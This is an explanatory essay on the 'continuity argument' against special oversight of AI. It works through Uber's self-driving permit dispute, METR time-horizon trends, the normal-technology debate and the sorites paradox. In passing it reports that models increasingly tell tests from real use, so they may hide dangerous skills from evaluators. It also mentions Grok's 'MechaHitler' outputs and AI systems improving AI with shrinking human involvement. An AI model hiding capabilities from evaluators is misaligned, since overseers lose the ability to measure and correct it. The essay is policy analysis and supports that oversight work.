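# Continuity arguments against special oversight and where they have failed before

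## What does the continuity argument say, and what counts as special oversight?

The continuity argument is a case against new regulation of a changing technology. Its core is the idea that each new version of a product is an ordinary step from the version before, so no version justifies oversight that earlier ones went without. Companies and regulators have reasoned this way about drugs, medical devices, banking and chemicals, and the same reasoning now turns up in disputes over artificial intelligence (AI). In full it runs:

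1. Each step in the technology differs little from the step before it.
2. The step before it needed no new rule.
3. The law should treat like cases alike.
4. So this step needs no new rule, and by the same reasoning neither will the next.

Premise 1 is a factual claim that engineers can check. Premise 2 is partly a record of what regulators did and partly a judgement that they were right to do it, and the two are easy to confuse. Premise 3 is a principle of fairness with real legal weight, under which a regulator that burdens one firm and spares its near-identical rival owes both an explanation. Because of the last line, anyone who accepts the argument for one version has in effect accepted it for every later version that arrives by small steps.

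### The technical form and the legal form

In December 2016, the ride-hailing company Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the permit that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required for testing autonomous vehicles on public roads. Anthony Levandowski, the Uber vice president in charge of the technology, defended the decision to reporters. According to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Informed the California DMV Its Rules Don't Apply to Their Cars* (2016), he said that the regulation did not apply to Uber and that technology of this type was already "commonplace on thousands of cars driving in the Bay Area" without a permit.

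The remark about commonplace technology is the technical form of the continuity argument, which holds that the product has barely changed. The remark about the regulation is the legal form, which holds that existing laws or approvals already cover the product, so no further oversight is needed. Uber combined the two, but engineers can settle the technical form by measuring the product, while the legal form depends on the wording of a statute or permit. A broadly written law can still cover a product that has changed a great deal, and even a trivial change can push a product past a threshold already set in law.

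*Uber defies California, keeps self-driving cars rolling* (2016) reported that Uber compared its cars to Teslas, whose Autopilot feature also steered while a human driver stood ready to take over. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Levandowski complained that the DMV had not explained how Uber's technology differed. He also asked why the DMV wanted a permit now, when it had known for over a month that the cars were on the road. This argument applies premise 2 over a very short period, because it treats a month of official silence as the precedent.

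The comparison with Autopilot was weaker than it looked. At least 23 other companies had obtained the California permit by March 2017, and Fortune (2017) listed Tesla among them. Uber's cars had a driver behind the wheel, as cars using Autopilot did, but the company was trying to build something similar to what Google and Ford were testing with permits. Uber's pilot lasted a week, and within three months the company was preparing to apply for a permit.

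A purely technical version of the continuity argument appeared in AI in April 2025, when OpenAI launched its GPT-4.1 models without the safety report that usually accompanies its releases. According to AllSides (2025), the company explained that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", meaning that it was not among the most advanced. OpenAI also said the model introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) and no new ways of interacting with it, according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. Researchers accused the company of lowering its standards. Both sides accepted that the model was better than some of its predecessors, since OpenAI itself advertised gains in programming, but they disagreed about whether a gain of that size called for a new report.

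### Claims that people confuse with it

The continuity argument compares a new technology with an existing one without claiming that the new one is harmless, so a dangerous product can pass if it resembles another dangerous product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, records that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A later model that differed only slightly from one of those would satisfy premise 1 and raise the same concern.

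The continuity argument also differs from the claim that existing law is adequate on its merits. Dean Ball, an American policy writer, opposes safety standards for the leading AI developers at present, but not because he thinks AI is like what came before. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he calls what is happening in AI strange and expects it to get stranger. He objects because he doubts that officials could design good standards, and because advanced AI will itself change which standards are possible and desirable. A critic could answer Ball by producing a well-designed standard, but to answer the continuity argument, a critic has to show that some step, or some run of steps, made a difference that matters.

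The claim that progress will be slow is the easiest of these to mistake for the continuity argument, because the phrase "small steps" can suggest slow progress.

### Continuous progress can be fast

AI forecasters have argued for years about whether progress will come smoothly or in jumps. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that it will be smooth. Working out how to build a slightly worse version of something is easier than working out how to build the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do whatever people can do) before anyone builds AGI. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but he defined "slow" as the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to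 double.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the view that progress will break sharply from past trends, later went through the essay with its author, Christiano. Their exchange takes up the essay's heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", which means that if weaker systems already speed up research and the economy, the world is further along at every earlier date than it would be if nothing much happened until a sudden breakthrough.

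AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by extrapolating the past trend and counting how many years of progress at the old rate a single advance delivered. By that test, computer chess jumped by a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years are rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified around five such jumps. This is good historical support for premise 1. But a technology that has always improved tenfold every year scores zero on this test, because it is exactly on trend. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would score close to zero, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. AI Impacts would not strictly call that a discontinuity, though the effect on people living through it could be much the same. AI Impacts doubted that such a loop would run far, since most feedback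 loops do not.

Recent measurements show AI progress that is both fast and smooth. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole record and about 131 days since 2023. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported a doubling about every 3.6 months on newer and harder tasks. At that rate, a model released one month after its predecessor would have a time horizon about 21% longer. A company could fairly describe each such release as an ordinary step, although twelve of them would add up to a tenfold gain.

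*Davidson on takeoff speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, uses Mount Everest to illustrate how continuous change can still be steep. No point on the mountain's face is much higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but you still would not want to ski down it. The post describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Many of the model's inputs are educated guesses, so the three-year figure should not be trusted much as a forecast, but the model does show that gradual progress could be that fast.

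*Continuous takeoff is a bad name* uses two simple graphs to show that smoothness and predictability are separate properties. An S-shaped curve is continuous, but its upper half is hard to predict from its lower half, while a staircase is full of jumps that are easy to predict after the first few steps. Predictability matters more for policy, because policymakers need to know whether the next stretch of progress will resemble the past closely enough for experience to be a guide. Even if progress is smooth, as Premise 1 holds, a rule that was unnecessary at one point on the curve may become necessary further along.

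### Special oversight, triggers and proxies

Every product is subject to general law, such as the law on fraud and negligence. Special oversight adds duties for one class of product or firm: prior testing, reporting, audits or a licence. California's rules for testing self-driving cars, which require a permit and accident reports, are a modest example. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are lighter still. They require large AI developers to document the catastrophic risks they see in their most powerful models and what they do about them. As *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* points out, neither law prescribes particular safeguards or includes a way to verify that a developer follows its own plan.

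Legislators also have to decide what the duties apply to. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the central dispute in AI policy as whether to regulate models or their uses. The continuity argument is a stronger objection to regulating models, because legislators then have to define which models are different enough to be covered. A rule about medical diagnosis doesn't need that definition, since it applies whichever model makes the diagnosis.

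Special oversight needs a trigger, the measurable condition that brings a product or firm under it, and a threshold, the value at which the trigger takes effect. With a speed limit, the trigger is the car's speed and the threshold is, say, 50 kilometres an hour. The limit is meant to reduce the danger of a crash, but no roadside device can measure that danger. The police therefore measure speed as a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the risk. Speed can overstate or understate the risk. An alert driver doing 55 on an empty road may endanger nobody, while a drunk driver doing 45 past a school breaks no speed limit. Countries keep the rule anyway because everyone knows the limit in advance and a radar gun can settle most disputes.

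The speed limit also gives the law a fixed baseline with which to compare each new case. The police compare a car's speed with the posted number, not with its speed a second earlier. The continuity argument uses a moving baseline, since it compares each version with the one just before. In AI, even the model being compared may keep changing as people use it, because developers are working on continual learning. An article in Lawfare notes that this would cause trouble for regulations that treat a model as an identifiable product with fixed capacities.

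### How developers build and test a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they run an enormous body of text through the model, and whenever it predicts the text badly, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to improve that prediction. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

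Post-training refines the base model. Its most important method at present is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a scoring process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones, and the model's weights are adjusted to make rewarded answers more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers have used this method to train "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Improvement used to come mostly from bigger pretraining runs, but since early 2025 a growing share has come from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Developers can also keep fine-tuning a model after release without repeating pretraining, so gains accumulate over successive rounds. This is one reason AI advances in many small steps, with few obvious places to draw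 a line between one product and the next.

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. People often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, to reach 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in the European Union's AI Act. In practice the developer would need more, because training runs do not reach the rated speed.

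Regulators care about this number as an indirect proxy for risk. More compute tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "a very imperfect proxy" because the link is indirect. Compute can also become a worse proxy over time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that laws based on the scale of pretraining will become less effective if capabilities keep rising in other ways.

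The alternative is a capability evaluation, in which testers give the model a set of tasks, often with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and score its performance. METR's time horizon comes from such evaluations. Others test whether a model can find flaws in software or guide someone through laboratory work. An evaluation measures something closer to the risk than a count of operations does, but testers can't begin until they have a trained model, and the results are hard to interpret. Performance in tests does not reliably predict performance in real use, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill may still have that skill.

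## What is the best case for treating each new AI model as an ordinary step?

The best-known defenders of treating AI as ordinary rely on continuity to very different degrees. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, relies on it most. OpenAI uses it to explain how it releases models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case, and their argument barely depends on AI advancing in small steps.

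### ITIF's argument from history

In *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, ITIF traces AI back through Alan Turing's work on algorithms in the 1930s, the first mathematics of neural networks in the 1940s and the turn to statistical methods in the 1990s. It credits the recent gains to internet data, faster processors and cheap cloud computing rather than any fundamental breakthrough, and expects progress to continue in the same way. Since no sharp boundary separates today's specialised systems from AGI, ITIF doubts there will be a moment when the world agrees that AGI has arrived.

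ITIF concludes that "evolutionary technology requires evolutionary, not revolutionary responses", and that the evidence does not support stringent regulation. It still expects some new rules, because it thinks governments and companies will manage AI's risks as they did those of earlier technologies, by adjusting rules and practices as they go.

The comparison with earlier technologies supports ITIF's case less than it seems. ITIF lists motor transport among the inventions that improved life with tolerable harm, but countries regulate cars with driving licences, crash tests and registration, all of which are special oversight. The age of the ideas is also a poor guide to their effects. If old ideas produced today's systems once developers had enough data and computing power, old ideas can change a great deal in a few years.

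ITIF makes a stronger argument when it says that lines are arbitrary. A legislator who wants a rule to begin when AI becomes "general" has to pick a point on a continuum, and a developer just above that point can fairly ask what makes its model different from one just below. In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, published an essay making a similar argument, subtitled "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". That claim is about effects on society, though, and a threshold could still be useful for other purposes, such as deciding which models to test.

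### OpenAI's series of systems

According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company once saw AGI as the moment when toy systems would turn into world-changing ones, and it at first withheld its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. It now describes the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

OpenAI derives from this a practice it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. Real use exposes faults that testers miss, which is a good practical reason for taking models one at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, and its developers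 had evidently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

OpenAI does not conclude that it should be free of outside oversight. It warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and accepts that a future model's risks may outweigh its benefits. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) called for independent audits before release. It also suggested that the most advanced developers might one day need to get outside review before training and limit how fast their training compute grows. *Hello World*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, calls the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and leaves open whether the whole field should slow down.

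Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that anyone who waits for visible effects before responding to exponential growth will respond too late. Fixing faults between releases works if they show up in time for the next release and the developer can withdraw the faulty model. OpenAI can retrain a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but no company can recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

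### Narayanan and Kapoor's slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean a technology like electricity or the internet, which transformed society but left people and institutions time to adapt. They distinguish AI methods, such as a better language model, from the applications companies build with them and from the adoption of those applications. A laboratory can improve a method quickly, but a hospital or factory takes years to reorganise around it. Electric power had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around production lines.

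Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected cases that doctors had already recognized. Generative AI has spread faster than tools of that kind, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the 40% of American adults who used it in August 2024 did so for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

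This case does not require each model to resemble the last. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, and they say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. They rely on continuity in society's response, so evidence of a jump in what models can do would not refute them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other objections to drastic regulation concern what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download. They argue that the knowledge needed to build a capable model is already widespread and costs keep falling, so a government would need increasingly harsh controls to keep such a policy working. If it succeeded, a few companies would supply everyone, and a flaw in one model could expose all the businesses that depend on it. Narayanan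 and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm wherever it comes from. For instance, they would guard against biological weapons by restricting dangerous materials and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) extended the argument in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary measures. The paper treats a measure as more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens those who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear controls were extraordinary in this sense, but they had a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium, and AI has no equivalent. The paper estimates that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. It also cites the American government's past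 restrictions on exporting encryption software and its investigation of a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Slow diffusion doesn't help the case on misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. Their answer depends instead on whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers. For years, security engineers have had automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no human can match. These tools were free to everyone, and defenders gained from them because they had better access to their own systems. But defenders did worse in the early days of the internet, when teenagers could bring down major shopping sites, and schools and hospitals may now face a similar period.

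The case is weakest on who will build resilience, which requires legislators to pass laws, agencies to cooperate and someone to pay for the security of small hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government's record on this is poor, and that even widely supported measures such as transparency and auditing had produced no concrete federal action. A country that rejects controls on models in favor of resilience may therefore end up with neither.

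Narayanan and Kapoor also point to existing laws on particular uses. The Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, including those that contain AI, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. When new high-stakes uses appear, they write, "we can and must regulate them", as regulators did by introducing circuit breakers for automated trading after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, stresses that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Ordinary policy can also involve strong intervention. A speaker in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* recalled that when railway companies controlled 90% of the coal market, American states and then the federal government made them charge customers equal prices.

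The best case for treating each new AI model as an ordinary step still includes a good deal of special oversight. It supports transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers, but opposes control over who may build or release a model.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The forecasters of the AI Futures Project, who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, answered in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They agree that progress will be continuous but expect it to become extremely steep. They think that within two to ten years, AI systems will be improving AI with less and less human help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far this has gone at Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

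The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor judged the speed of AI adoption by the most cautious users, when the boldest users determine it. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis predictors, but doctors started using ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Such surveys count anyone who uses AI at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted figures like these. The group replies that hours of use are a bad measure too, since an official could get a national tariff formula from a chatbot in a single session.

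Their better point is that AI companies are lightly regulated, know the technology well and can use a new model the day it works. If the first large effects occur inside those companies, slow adoption by hospitals and factories gives the public little protection. The forecasters also doubt that companies are as careful as the normal-technology view requires. Shortly before they wrote, the social network X had released an untested update to its chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". X briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The episode fits both accounts, because the company corrected the fault, but only after the public had found it.

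*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) comes closest to a reply. It compares their view with *AI 2027* and stresses that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan conceded more in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), telling a machine-learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In a separate note, Narayanan predicted that people will remain a bottleneck even after AI can do every task that anyone can specify, but also called a fully closed loop of AI research a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether and how fast that loop will close, so the speed of recent progress is important evidence.

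### How large is one step?

METR's time horizon gives a rough measure. METR fits a curve to each model's results on a large collection of software tasks. For a task that takes a skilled person *t* hours, the model's chance of success is roughly

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter. If *b* is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 27-hour horizon would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about seven hours.

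The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. Those two figures imply a doubling about every 4.2 months, but they come from different sets of tasks, so METR's own figure of 3.6 months is the better guide to the current pace.

At that pace, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so a company that releases a model every two months raises it by about 47% each time, and a year's progress is tenfold. When METR first published the trend, in March 2025, the doubling time was about seven months. A two-month step then raised the horizon by only 22%, and a year's progress was about 3.3-fold. A step that looks ordinary beside the previous release is therefore more than twice as large now as it was then.

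Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that progress would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

Single steps are much harder to measure than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes two Claude models released two and a half months apart. The estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, far more than the trend would predict. But the 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 hours to 66, so it might have been barely better than the old one or more than ten times better. One cause is that few long tasks have a known human completion time. In January 2026, METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

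The estimated pace of progress is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. But multiplying the horizon by the same amount may not always be an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

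Another dispute is how far the trend applies outside the test. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls it an important limitation that all the original tasks were in software engineering or research. The November update added tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The result did not surprise Kapoor. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measure with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

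These gaps support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that test scores overstate usefulness at work. They are less reassuring about misuse, because someone who tries to break into a computer can check whether it worked.

A trend can also change speed without a visible jump. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly each one predicts text after its first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A policymaker who extrapolated the earlier trend in late 2025 would have badly underestimated how far the loss would fall by autumn 2026.

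### The dispute over emergent abilities

An earlier argument about jumps began in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In arithmetic, a typical case, models scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes, and then scores rose steeply.

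Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argued that the scoring had created most of the jumps. Suppose an answer is ten symbols long and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each symbol right 50% of the time will produce a perfect answer about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per symbol, that rises to 11%, and at 95%, to 60%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, much of the suddenness disappeared.

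In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance was no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. If that pattern holds, models will reach these thresholds sooner when loss falls faster. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that fine-tuning small models on a task can help predict when larger models will become able to do it, though only for models trained with up to about four times as much compute.

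Regulators sometimes have good reason to use all-or-nothing scoring. Someone who gets only nine stages right in a ten-stage laboratory procedure for making a toxin does not end up with the toxin. If a new model raises the chance of getting each stage right from 80% to 95%, its developer could reasonably call that an ordinary improvement, but the chance of completing the whole procedure would rise more than fivefold.

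## Does it follow from small steps that no line is needed?

A developer can be right to call each improvement ordinary and still be wrong to call the whole series ordinary. Inferring the second claim from the first follows the pattern of the sorites paradox, which is named after the Greek word for a heap and usually credited to Eubulides, who lived in the 4th century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. Adding a single grain can't turn something that is not a heap into one, so two grains do not make a heap either, and neither do three. Repeated enough times, this reasoning leads to the false conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap.

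According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), an argument of this kind needs at least three things: a series of cases in order, only a slight difference between neighbours, and a description that is true of the first case and false of the last. In the continuity argument, the cases are successive versions of a product and the description is "needs no special oversight". Everyone agrees that this is true of a spell checker, but they disagree about whether it becomes false of later versions. Someone who thinks AI will never need special oversight may be right, but has to support that view with evidence about where AI is going, because the small size of the steps doesn't support it.

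The paradox also works in reverse. Removing one grain from a heap of a million leaves a heap, so by the same reasoning a single grain is a heap. A regulator could start from a system that plainly needs oversight, such as one that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, remove one small improvement at a time, and conclude that spell checkers need a licence. The same form of argument supports this conclusion as well as it supports the conclusion that no system needs special oversight, so it is not evidence for either.

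Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the argument, though most reject one of the premises. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that a sharp boundary exists but we can't know where it is. Supervaluationists think the meaning of "heap" leaves several acceptable places for the boundary. Wherever we put it, some grain makes the difference, but no single grain makes the difference for every acceptable placement. On a third view, truth comes in degrees, so each premise can be very nearly true while a million tiny shortfalls add up to a false conclusion. The most drastic response is that vague words, including "safe" and "ordinary" as well as "heap", are incoherent or apply to nothing.

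Diana Raffman's account helps explain why the reasoning is so persuasive. When we look at two neighbouring cases together, we ought to give them the same label. We then wrongly infer that the label always carries over when we judge the second case by itself. Premise 3 of the continuity argument, that the law should treat like cases alike, can lead us to the same mistake. It is a good reason to treat version 9 like version 8 when both are before a regulator, but it can't show that the regulator was right about version 8.

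A distinction can be real without a sharp boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* defines a vague term as one with borderline cases, but such a term can also have plenty of clear cases. LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* uses "line-drawing fallacy" for the inference that two things do not really differ because nobody can say exactly where one becomes the other. For example, nobody knows how many hairs separate a bald man from one with a full head of hair, but people can still tell the two apart.

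### The self-torturer

Harm can behave in the same way as heaps, which matters because a defender of the continuity argument might reply that regulators care about harm and not about the word "heap". The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man attached to an electrical device with settings numbered from 0 to 1,000. Philosophy, et cetera's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) explains that each setting raises the current by too little for him to feel. He can tell settings apart if they are far enough from each other, and some of the high ones are excruciating.

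Once a week the man can try out the dial's settings, then either stay where he is or move up by one. He receives $10,000 for each move up, the sum given in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), but he can never turn the dial back. Every week the offer looks excellent because he can't detect the change. If he always accepts, after about 19 years he has $10 million and is in agony, and he would give up all the money to be back at setting zero.

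His mistake is to chain the trades together, not to miscalculate any one of them. Futility Closet points out that he may prefer setting 51 to setting 4, and setting 103 to setting 51, without preferring 103 to 4.

Quinn thought the man should pick an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. This is harder to defend than it sounds, because on the usual theory of rational choice nobody should turn down an option they prefer, all things considered, and when the man reaches his stopping point he will prefer the next setting. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that each advance satisfies the man's preferences better than staying put, but argues that he sometimes ought not to advance. A legislator could likewise grant that the next AI model is a net benefit considered by itself, and still refuse to let the series continue past a certain point without outside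 checks.

White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, says it is common for an act to do insubstantial harm once but a great deal when repeated. One approach White considers concerns when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. This matters for thresholds because a legislature that raises its threshold whenever a product comes near it has no stopping point.

Different people can take the steps. *Thought experiment 11* (Edmonds, 2025) introduces a related puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit with the example of a garden lawn. One person walking across it makes no perceptible difference, but if everyone does so, the lawn is ruined. When several developers compete, each can truthfully describe its new model as only slightly ahead of a rival's. The models then keep advancing even if no company thinks it has taken more than one step.

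### Two calculations

Suppose a regulator reviews a product only if a new version scores more than 10% above the previous one on some measure of risk. A manufacturer brings out twenty new versions, each 5% above the last. None of them leads to a review, but the last scores 2.65 times as high as the original:

1.05^20 ≈ 2.65

If the regulator had compared each version with the original, the second would have prompted a review, because its score was 10.25% higher than the original's. Even a regulator that waited for the score to double would have acted at the fifteenth. Compounding also makes the total increase larger. If each version had added 5% of the original score instead of 5% of the previous one, twenty versions would have exactly doubled the score.

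In the second example, a small step changes what happens next. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the present one. A reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons has 1,000 × *k*^*n* neutrons after *n* generations. The table shows the number after 500 generations as *k* rises in equal steps.

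| Multiplication factor *k* | Neutrons after 500 generations |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.99 | about 7 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | about 145,000 |
| 1.02 | about 20 million |

An observer who had seen only the step from *k* = 0.98 to 0.99 would reasonably conclude that an extra 0.01 makes little practical difference, since the reaction dies out either way. Two steps later, at 1.01, the reaction runs away, even though the physics is the same throughout and *k* never jumps.

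Advocates of halting the development of superintelligent AI use the same example. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* compares the chain reaction with the evolution of the human brain, which is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts. It suggests that AI could cross a similar threshold, perhaps once AI systems can build better AI systems, but says that nobody knows where any such threshold is or how close current systems are to it. In the nuclear case, physicists can say exactly which value of *k* matters. The chain reaction shows that smooth progress doesn't rule out an abrupt change in results, but the comparison with chimpanzees is weak evidence that AI has a threshold of this kind.

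### The four conditions

Taking steps one at a time is often sensible, and the examples suggest four conditions that make it safe. These conditions are a synthesis of the cases, not an established legal test.

1. Harm shows before the next step. The self-torturer can't feel what a single setting has done to him, so he gets no warning at the moment when he has to choose.
2. The baseline is fixed. A regulator who compares each version with the one before can miss a 2.65-fold change that would be obvious beside the original.
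3. Effects do not compound or tip. Twenty increases of 5% come to more than 100%, and in a chain reaction the step past *k* = 1 has consequences that earlier steps of the same size did not have.
4. A bad step can be undone. If the self-torturer could turn back the dial, he could go as far as he liked, find out where the pain outweighed the money, and return.

When all four hold, mistakes are small, visible and temporary, and a regulator can learn from them without much harm. OpenAI's iterative deployment works best under these conditions. The conditions can also partly make up for one another. For example, a harm that takes years to appear is less worrying if it is easy to reverse, and an irreversible change is less worrying if its effects are plain from the start.

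Mowshowitz's warning about exponential growth applies when the first and third conditions both fail. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of bacteria that double every hour. The colony takes a day or two to become visible, then only hours to cover the dish. Seven hours before the dish is full, the bacteria cover less than 1% of it.

If a condition fails, "it is only a small step" is no longer a good reason to leave a product alone, but a regulator still needs evidence that the series leads to some harm worth preventing before imposing special oversight. Word processors, for example, have grown for decades, each version building on the last, and nobody needs a licence to release a bigger one.

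### Every line is partly arbitrary

If the evidence is there and a legislature wants to draw a line, ITIF is right that the line would be arbitrary. That objection is old, and U.S. Supreme Court justices argued about it in *Louisville Gas Co. v. Coleman* (1928).

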